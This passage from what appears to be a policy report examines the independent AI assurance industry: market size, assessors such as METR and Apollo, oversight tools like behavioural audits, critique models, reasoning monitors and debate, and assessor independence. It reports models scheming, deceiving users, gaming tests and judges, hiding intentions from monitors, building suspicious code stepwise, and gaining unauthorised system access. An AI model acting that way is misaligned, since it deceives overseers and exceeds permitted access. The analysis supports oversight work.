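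Most of the large market figures come from this kind of work. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, with 12,572 employees. Together they generated £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is roughly their revenue minus what they paid other companies for goods and services. Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance.

| Type of firm supplying AI assurance in the UK, 2024 | Number | Share of firms |
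|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| Companies that use AI and do assurance in-house | 33 | 6% |

The specialists generated about £360 million of the total, an average of just over £4 million each. Most were small. Their number had risen from 17 in a study the year before. AI developers were the largest group, which means that many companies in the British "assurance market" also build AI. A year later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledged that third-party firms were a relatively small part of the market. It estimated that 161 assurance firms were based in the UK and repeated the figure of 524 for all companies in the market.

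Assurance is a small part of the UK's AI sector. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the sector's revenue at £23.9 billion and its value added at £11.8 billion. Assurance would be about 9% of that value added and specialist assurance about 3%, although the assurance figures come from a separate study that counted firms differently.

Forecasts of the market's growth deserve little weight. In 2024 DSIT estimated that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent rate. In 2025 the government raised the forecast to more than £18.8 billion, provided it could remove the barriers to widespread use of AI. The estimate of the market's current size had not changed.

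Very little of the British total can concern frontier models. The specialists' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. DSIT also left out nonprofits, as Apollo still was at the time, so its figures exclude some of the organisations closest to frontier development. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI for nonprofits and government institutes. Even if all of them lived in Britain, they would equal only 2% or 3% of the British assurance workforce. Several members of the Brundage team work for assessors and would benefit from a larger industry, but their estimate rests on public staffing figures and would have to be far too low for frontier work to make up more than a small share of the British total.

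### Government institutes that test models

The largest assessor is a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has considerably less. Both have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. The European Commission and nine countries, including Japan, Kenya and Singapore, belong to an international network that coordinates government testing of AI models, and most members took part in a joint test of AI agents in 2025.

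These institutes are not independent suppliers like Engelhard, because they have no sales that depend on whether or when governments require more testing. They therefore have less reason than a company to exaggerate how well a test works, but they also cannot profit from improving it or arguing for a stricter rule. Their closest equivalent in the car industry is the California Air Resources Board, which tested the 1976 Volvo but did not make its converter.

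Governments can still help suppliers to develop. The UK institute is among METR's donors, and the British government set aside £11 million for new assurance methods for highly capable AI. Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private organisations and have governments set the rules and supervise the auditors. They doubt that public agencies can hire and keep enough specialists or move as fast as developers, and they think it risky to give one institution too much power over AI oversight. The UK institute is a partial exception on hiring, since it has more technical staff than METR and Apollo combined.

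### AVERI

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes frontier AI audits but does not carry them out. Miles Brundage, who had spent seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser, launched it in January 2026. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, that AVERI was a think tank and was not trying to sign up large companies as customers. It studies the standards that audits should meet and the policies that would encourage auditing. Brundage expected existing accounting and testing firms, or new start-ups, to do the audits.

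When it launched, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. The target comes to about $460,000 per person per year, including all other costs, which is a rough guide to how expensive this expertise is. Its donors include the philanthropy Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes its own AI standards and wants auditors to check whether companies meet them. Unlike METR, AVERI accepts donations from frontier developers' employees, except executives.

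AVERI mostly does the lobbying that a supplier would do, but it has no product to sell. The catalyst makers' trade association existed because its members had factories to keep busy. AVERI can argue for audits without being suspected of wanting the contracts, but it cannot answer a developer's objection by offering to do the work. The AI Evaluator Forum, of which AVERI is a founding member, includes organisations that can do the work. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which called on every frontier developer to bring in independent evaluators.

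### What outsiders have invented

Outside organisations have developed useful new methods, mostly for measuring AI systems. METR developed an early version of the policy under which developers promise stronger safeguards as their models reach measured levels of capability, and many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. It also created the time-horizon evaluation, which estimates the length of task an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a person needs for it. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* mentions this evaluation among the outside ones that supplement the company's own. In December 2024 Apollo tested six frontier models and found that several could scheme when strongly encouraged to pursue a goal.

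These inventions are more like the EPA's driving test than the catalytic converter. They can reveal that a system is dangerous but do not make it safer. Tools such as Goodfire's platform and Watcher are closer to the converter, because a developer can use them to correct a model during training or stop an agent that misbehaves. Apollo has also helped OpenAI test a training method that discourages scheming, but the method was OpenAI's.

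It is also harder to tell whether an oversight tool works than whether a catalytic converter does, since a converter could be tested against a limit of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile. Standards for AI assurance are still developing, and in 2025 the UK government found that no accredited body certified the skills of the people who provide it. The government cited research by the World Privacy Forum suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Those tools are mostly for ordinary business AI, but Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the science of frontier evaluation is also unsettled. If nobody can reliably test a tool, a regulator can do little to rebut a developer who says it doesn't work.

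### How much work the industry could do

The industry's clearest weakness is that it has too few people. If ten developers each hosted four outside teams, as OpenAI plans to, and each team had six members, the teams would need 240 people. That is most of the world's specialist workforce, as Brundage and colleagues estimated it in January. Many in that workforce are employed by governments or in administration and could not join such a team.

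Brundage and colleagues think the industry could soon provide basic audits for all frontier developers by recruiting from related fields, but that it could not provide the most demanding audits that soon. Developers currently differ in how much they use outside audits. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly use outside assessors, Google DeepMind says less about its arrangements, and Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent when the paper appeared. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese model that an outside organisation had tested before release.

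Money is part of the problem, because assessors and developers compete for the same small group of researchers. METR's head wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that hiring was the central constraint on its work, and blamed the rapidly rising pay at AI companies. Epoch AI's *Funders* records a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress. Donors would have to make many grants of that size to match what developers can spend.

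Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate frontier models from the inside. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, several times the UK institute's budget. Corning similarly decided to build a factory before it had a finished converter part, but it was preparing for a legal deadline, while Anthropic and Accenture are acting on a voluntary promise. Anthropic is also helping to pay for an industry that will assess it, which the automakers did not do.

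Anthropic's share, at least $200 million a year, also gives a sense of how much more a developer can spend than a nonprofit assessor, though it does not measure the company's own safety work. Brundage and colleagues write that outside assessors usually have a fraction of the computing power, staff and specialised tools that developers have, and often get only days or weeks to examine a model.

Training more assessors will take time. In Britain a consortium has begun work on establishing a profession, but techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* reports that there is still no agreed list of the skills an assessor needs and no professional body to uphold standards. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires independent outside evaluations only if the developer can find qualified assessors, so a shortage could excuse developers from using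 them, much as doubts about converter production helped the automakers win their suspension in 1973.

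## Can outsiders build oversight tools when frontier developers make their own?

Outside firms can already supply some oversight tools. Whether they can supply a particular one depends mostly on how closely it is tied to the way a developer trains its models.

The catalytic converter suited outside suppliers because it attaches to a finished engine. Some oversight tools are just as separate because they need only a finished model's output. Others work during training, when the developer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An outside firm can supply these tools only if the developer adopts its method or gives it access to the training process. Interpretability tools such as Goodfire's record a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer, and recording them normally requires access to the weights too.

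Automated behavioural audits are the easiest of four leading oversight methods to separate from the developer's own work, followed by critique models and then monitoring of written reasoning. Debate is the hardest to separate when developers use it in training.

### Automated behavioural audits

In an automated behavioural audit, one AI model tests another. Anthropic released Petri, its tool for such audits, as open-source software in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction about what to investigate. An "auditor" model then holds a long conversation with the target model, playing its users and simulating the tools it can call. A "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or flattery. According to Anthropic, testing an idea this way takes only minutes of hands-on work. In an early trial on 14 frontier models with 111 starting instructions, Petri drew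 out deception, cooperation with human misuse and attempts to undermine oversight.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models tend to sabotage AI research. Outsiders can run Petri on any model they can reach through an API, which lets other software send the model requests and receive its answers.

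An outside organisation now develops Petri as well. Anthropic handed it to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic wanted people across the industry to see Petri's results as neutral and credible, which is difficult when the test's owner also makes some of the models being tested.

Audits still work better with the developer's help. A model can often detect a test from its artificial details, and may then behave differently. The latest version of Petri has an add-on that makes tests more realistic by using the model's real standing instructions and surrounding software. Developers have both for their own products, but an outsider may have to ask for them.

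### Critique models

A critique model points out flaws in another model's work, so that whoever checks the work knows where to look. OpenAI researchers trained early critics for summaries in 2022 and for code in 2024. The critics helped people find mistakes, but they also reported some that weren't there. In the 2022 study, larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics.

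Outsiders have tested critics without training any. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked a weaker model to judge whether a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems were right. In the comparison condition, the stronger model argued for its own answer. In the other, a second copy of the stronger model also said whether it agreed and why.

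The critic improved the judge's performance in three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The gain came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and made no difference, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's argument instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic that is no better than the judge at this task has little to offer. Further argument between the two sides after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

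An outside firm could sell a critic as a separate product, because a critic needs only the task and the answer. The firm would have difficulty getting a good enough model. It would probably have to rent one from a frontier developer, perhaps the developer whose work it was checking, or use a weaker model that anyone can download. The size of the market is also unclear, because research papers on critics do not establish that developers rely on critics for everyday work.

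### Monitoring written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that such monitoring had caught models subverting coding tests, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. The accompanying paper, *CoT Monitoring*, found that reading the chain of thought could be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs, and that GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model. Outside suppliers may therefore not need a model as capable as the one they monitor.

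OpenAI uses a monitor of this kind on its internal coding agents. It covers more than 99.9% of their traffic, according to IT Brief Australia. In one case, an agent built suspicious code in small steps so that no single step looked wrong. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them.

The monitor is separate software, so an outside firm could make one, as Apollo is doing with Watcher. But this method requires the model's raw reasoning, which developers often withhold. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave ordinary API customers only summaries. Anthropic offered them full text or summaries, but left the reasoning out by default for its Fable and Mythos models. Assessors have had more access than customers. The four developers that took part in METR's early 2026 assessment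 let METR read their models' raw reasoning.

Even full access is not enough if the reasoning stops being informative. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for monitoring to work:

1. The model has to reason in writing to do complex tasks.
2. People can read the text.
3. The text reflects what the model actually computed.
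4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour.
5. Reading the reasoning reveals more than watching the model's actions would.

A supplier can improve the monitor, but the first three conditions depend mainly on how the developer designs and trains the model. For example, OpenAI found that penalising a model for "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intentions.

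These conditions are already weakening. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models', and that the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Media reports suggested that a new architecture let it do more of its thinking internally, but OpenAI had not categorically confirmed this. Google DeepMind also found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, though its reasoning remained legible.

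Engelhard similarly depended on oil companies to sell unleaded gasoline. Congress and the EPA could require cleaner fuel, but no comparable rule makes developers keep a model's reasoning readable. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a measure for each of the five conditions. Between them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reported every measure, but none had reported all five.

Outsiders would also need the models' raw reasoning to reproduce the developers' figures, including results from the tests that OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced. A monitor also has to be running to catch anything. OpenAI said its monitoring system would probably have caught the agents that hacked Hugging Face, but the system was not running at the time.

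### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate, a method in which two models argue in front of a judge. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. It may not be able to find the flaw in a difficult answer, but might recognise the flaw when the opposing model points it out. A developer can use debate to check a finished model or to train a new one.

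Google DeepMind has tried it in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, worked on a common problem with using an AI judge to reward a model for good answers. The model can learn to fool the judge, so that its rewards rise while its answers get worse. Their version of debate worked as follows:

1. The model, playing "Alice", solves a mathematics problem.
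2. The same model, playing "Bob", criticises the solution.
3. A weaker model, which does not learn during training, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob gets the rest. If Alice wins six votes, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
5. The model's weights change in response to both rewards, so it learns to solve problems and to criticise solutions.

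Without Bob, the model learned to fool the judge and its accuracy fell. Adding Bob kept the judge reliable for much longer, and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model that learned from an answer key, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the other two.

Bob could also cheat by exploiting the judge's preference for long critiques. In early trials without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle flaw.

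No outside firm could attach this system to a finished model, because debate training changes all the model's weights. Google DeepMind also used its own training algorithm and problem set. An outsider could invent a better form of debate and publish or license it, but the developer would have to build it into training. Debate training is therefore closer to electronic engine control, where automakers led, than to the catalytic converter.

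An outsider who cannot run such training may also draw the wrong conclusions. Elasky and colleagues found that replies to the critic did not help finished models, but warned that this result might not hold in training. Kenton and colleagues found that the model fooled a weaker judge sooner, but that letting Alice reply to Bob made up for this.

Debate may also not be ready for developers to depend on. The Google DeepMind experiments covered only mathematics, where researchers could check the answers, and do not show that the company trains its products this way. Results also vary with the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that in one setting debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

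The table sorts the methods from most to least separable.

| Method | What an outside supplier needs | What depends on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Automated behavioural audits | API access to the model | Realistic test conditions |
| Critique models | The task, the answer and a strong enough critic | Training the model to act on critiques |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | The model's raw reasoning | Keeping the reasoning readable and truthful |
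| Debate in training | The weights, training data and computing power | The whole training process |

### How much access auditors would need

An outsider checking a developer's oversight also needs access. The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 start with black-box access, where the outsider can only send a model requests and see its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access includes everything, even the weights.

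| Level | Length | Main access | Estimated cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of the model, plus its written reasoning; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already in January 2026 |
| 2, moderate assurance | Months | Grey-box access; samples of training logs and data; records of computing use; interviews with staff | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
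| 3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; power to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

A Level 1 auditor relies mostly on the company's own account of how it operates. At Level 2, the auditor reproduces some of the company's tests and can find carelessness or selectively reported results, but probably not a determined cover-up. Level 3 would catch most concealment, and Level 4 should detect even relatively small secret training runs. The dates for Levels 3 and 4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon, and the costs are rough guesses. If they are roughly right, a frontier developer could easily afford them,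 so staff and access are bigger obstacles than price.

Level 1 access would be enough to run Petri, a critic or a reasoning monitor. An auditor would need at least the training records available at Level 2 to check how a developer had used debate in training. Even Level 3 would only let an auditor inspect the training, and would not give an outside firm any right to change it. In December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access, often the same as any customer's.

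The developers' own description of what outsiders can do is narrower. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published that August, gives outside assessors three roles:

- **Confirmation:** they repeat the developer's tests, review its methods or check whether the evidence supports its conclusions.
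- **Robustness:** they test the model with their own methods, or attack its safeguards as a malicious user would.
- **Supplementation:** they design tests in fields where the developer lacks expertise, such as biological weapons, or help out when it is short of staff.

Supplementation is closest to a parts supplier's role, but it covers only testing a model, not changing how the developer trains it. The Forum says assessments should complement internal safety work without replacing it. It also says assessors should get only the minimum information they need and developers should protect their weights and training data. Level 3 would require access to both. Each side has a stake in the position it takes, since the Forum represents developers and the Brundage team includes assessors.

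Some developers have since gone further than the Forum's minimum. Anthropic said in October 2026 that because it cannot publish details such as how it trains its models, it gives evaluators deep access and lets them report their conclusions. Technology could also make access safer. The nonprofit OpenMined, working with Anthropic and the UK institute, has tested software that runs an evaluation in a protected area of a chip, which keeps the model private from the evaluator and the test private from the developer. So far it has worked only on small systems not in commercial use.

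### What outsiders can build on

Outsiders do not always need a frontier developer's permission, because they can experiment on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Elasky and colleagues used such models in three of their five pairs, including two models from OpenAI. Outsiders can also train these models. According to Kenton and colleagues, a separate team led by Wells trained debaters on an open-weight Qwen model. The model's answers improved, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections, much as Google DeepMind's critic learned to win with long ones.

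Tests on open-weight models can also mislead a supplier about what will work on a frontier model, whereas Engelhard could test its converters on Ford's own cars. In Elasky's experiments, both pairs that gained nothing from a critic were open-weight, and the pairs that gained were the most capable. A firm that had tested only OpenAI's open-weight models would have concluded that critics don't help.

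Academic researchers can develop methods and give them away. In 2024, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues at New York University trained models to debate questions about written passages. Elasky and colleagues then built their experiments on Arnesen's software. Academics also gave an early warning about debate in 2023, when a New York University study found that it helped if skilled people argued but not if GPT-4 did.

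Developers also release tools openly, and the clearest example is Petri, a tool for behavioural audits. When Meridian Labs received it, Anthropic and a government institute were already using it. A new organisation would have needed a long time to attract such users to its own tool. Engelhard's free patent licences similarly helped other catalyst makers. But those companies could still charge for their catalysts, whereas a company that wants to sell behavioural audits now has to compete with a good free tool.

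### Secrecy, computing costs and purchases

Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from one another. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the removals. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, but readers cannot check the conclusions against the removed evidence, and other toolmakers cannot use it to improve their products.

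Computing costs push outsiders toward cheaper experiments. In Google DeepMind's debate training, the model took longer to reach its best accuracy because only about half of each batch of examples taught it to solve problems, and because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. Elasky and colleagues did no training but still relied on a grant from Coefficient Giving and free computing credits from Thinking Machines, an AI company. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that repeating a developer's own tests can also be expensive.

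An AI developer may also buy a successful outside firm. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for weaknesses such as data leaks and misuse of tools. More than a quarter of the Fortune 500 used Promptfoo's tools. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents, and to continue the free open-source version. This could spread good testing to many more companies, but OpenAI would then own tests that may be used to evaluate its own models. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by giving Petri away.

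Developers can also buy the technology for secure access. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* that Anthropic acquired Opaque in October 2026. Opaque's technology lets AI systems use sensitive data while the hardware keeps the data protected. Although Opaque does not make oversight tools, similar technology could help outside assessors work on confidential models, if Anthropic chose to use it that way.

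GM had its own large converter programme but still bought its catalysts from Engelhard, which knew more about them. Outside toolmakers rarely have that kind of lead over a frontier developer, which has better models and access to their internals. Their advantage is more likely to be specialist knowledge, experience with several developers' systems, or independence. If a developer buys the firm, it gains the knowledge, but the firm is no longer independent.

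## Could AI assessors afford to contradict the developers they depend on?

AI assessors can criticise frontier developers in public, as METR did several times in 2026. In most cases, though, METR faulted the developer's evidence but agreed that the risk was low. It also relied on access that the developer was free to withdraw.

An assessor can depend on a developer for money, access or both. If the developer pays, the assessor may lose income by reporting something unwelcome. An assessor that takes no payment still needs access to the developer's models, records and staff. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may feel pressure to soften their findings to keep access to future models. Engelhard was less exposed to this pressure because it could keep testing its own converters whatever Chrysler did.

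### Who should pay the assessor?

Philanthropy and developers currently pay for most AI assessment. Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk in letting assessors compete for contracts from the companies they assess, because those companies can choose a lenient assessor. They write that this kind of competition reduced financial auditing to rubber-stamping before the 2008 crisis.

Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, is an earlier example. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron, so a harsh audit could have cost it both. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also created a board to inspect auditors, funded mostly by a compulsory fee on listed companies. But the companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues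 want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which would make it riskier for assessors to be lenient but wouldn't remove their motive to be.

Research on pollution suggests that changing how auditors get work can make them more honest. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, cites a field experiment by Duflo and colleagues (2013) in Gujarat, India. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool, and had other people repeat a sample of their measurements. Those auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the pooled payment. Measurements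 are also easier to repeat on a chimney than on an AI model that may be hiding its intentions.

A pooled fund for frontier AI would not have to be very large. If a thorough audit costs $5 million a year, in line with rough estimates for the higher assurance levels, auditing ten developers would cost $50 million a year. Anthropic alone has promised to invest at least four times that each year in evaluation. But developers could stop paying into a voluntary fund, so a government would probably have to make them contribute. Brundage and colleagues list industry levies and funds run by regulators among the possible arrangements. They also suggest that insurers could pay, since an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. They recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence of how well they work.

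Philanthropy protects an assessor from financial pressure by developers but makes it depend on a few donors, who may have conflicts of their own. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic. Donations are also small by the industry's standards. METR (2025) told potential donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. *The situation we are in* quotes a statement describing METR and other independent organisations as "woefully under-resourced" compared with the scale and pace of AI development. But the shortage of experienced assessors gives METR some bargaining power, because a developer that dropped it would have trouble finding a comparable replacement.

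Governments can pay assessors without giving developers any say, but this can make assessment slower and less flexible. Stein and colleagues compared auditing in nine industry settings, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. Public bodies tended to take more control where the risks were severe and uncertain, safety was expensive to verify, and auditors had to see sensitive information. Auditors that companies chose could adapt more easily, but the hope of being chosen again gave them a reason to be lenient.

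For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need inside access to a model. Private firms could do most black-box tests, as well as governance and security audits, under public supervision. Their comparison with other industries shows how the work is divided, but not which arrangement catches more problems. Speed also matters more in AI than in many of those industries, because a developer can change a model within weeks, and an independent verdict on the old version may then be of little use.

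### METR's October 2026 review

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from the models it had by July 15. The company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low in February to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

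On October 20, METR published an outside assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers saw Anthropic's internal version of the report but no other evidence, and described their review as relatively lightweight.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason will weaken as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

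Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes to the wording and methodology after hearing Anthropic's comments, but Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic therefore allowed METR to publish serious criticism that Anthropic could have suppressed. This is only partly reassuring, because the review still accepted Anthropic's overall rating. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have allowed METR to publish a finding that the risk was high, or whether METR would have worded such a finding more cautiously because of the veto. The review also appeared more than three months after the last date the risk report covered, when Anthropic already had newer models.

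### Other public disagreements

METR had already criticised Anthropic in May. Anthropic had argued in its February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey that had too few people and questions that weren't detailed enough, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field since its release.

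METR published two versions of that review, one of the report as METR first received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. It recommended the original version. Publishing both is useful because a developer can otherwise fix its mistakes before outsiders learn that an assessor found them.

METR does not seem to have lost access because of the criticism, since Anthropic gave it employee-like access five months later. Chrysler, by contrast, had turned to another catalyst maker within months of Engelhard's testimony, though the testimony may not have been the reason. But Anthropic chooses what an assessor sees, and its choices have varied. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, Anthropic shared five passages that it had removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. In October METR had only the internal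 report.

METR had much better access for two assessments it published on November 5. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers. METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version said it was plausible that the speed-up exceeded a factor of 2, and from its figures METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

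In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR came closer to contradicting Anthropic than it had in its October review, and could do so partly because it had seen more.

However, better access did not give the public better evidence. METR had sole control of its conclusions, but Anthropic's removals kept most of the best evidence private. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

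Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and developers rarely make claims precise enough to verify. If Cotra is right, other researchers need the underlying evidence as well as an assessor's verdict, because even an honest and well-informed assessor could be wrong.

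Other assessors have disagreed with developers. In May 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company, because the model schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic published the advice in its system card, said it had largely fixed the problem, and released a later version. Assessors have also been constrained by time. METR reported in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software.

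Most of these disagreements involve Anthropic, which commissions more public reviews of its reasoning than most developers do and so gives assessors more to criticise. The number of disagreements therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's evidence is the worst.

### What METR left unsaid

METR has been unusually open about its compromises. In its assessment of four developers in early 2026, no company could veto the public report, but each could withdraw without an announcement, so the public cannot know whether another company took part and left. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships influenced the project's design and some smaller decisions. It objected to relatively few of the companies' redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question.

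METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful assessor might have dropped some of those claims anyway. Avoiding comparisons is a bigger loss. In 1973, the gap between GM and Chrysler made it much harder for Chrysler to blame the technology alone.

Personal ties add to the pressure. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules that apply to accountants. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The objection about authority is the strongest, because METR could house its staff elsewhere but cannot give itself a right to enter Anthropic. Strict rules on social ties would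 exclude many of the few people who know how to test frontier models.

Anthropic's conditions for independence focus more on money than on access. Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial conditions, but any assessor that works inside a developer and uses its systems depends on it operationally to some extent.

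Outside scrutiny can still produce evidence that a developer would have missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth incident in a set that the search had overlooked. METR had not yet read anything. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

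Assessors now supply some of the proof a regulator would need, but they are in a weaker position than the catalyst makers were. Engelhard owned the converter it tested, could publish the results, and stood to sell more converters if the EPA believed them. METR works with evidence that belongs to the developer and gains no sales by contradicting the developer. Having no sales to gain makes METR less likely to exaggerate, but also gives it less reason to risk a confrontation. Assessors have also mostly questioned whether models are safe enough, whereas Engelhard testified that a stricter standard was achievable. A regulator that wanted to force better oversight methods would need both kinds of evidence.

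### Do assurance firms lobby for stricter rules?

AI assurance organisations do some lobbying, most of it by nonprofits, which tend to be cautious. METR was much less blunt in its March 2025 response to a US government consultation than Engelhard had been with the EPA. It recommended preparing rules that would make developers report large training runs and accept outside oversight of their safety plans, and asked the government to consider such rules "as future circumstances may warrant".

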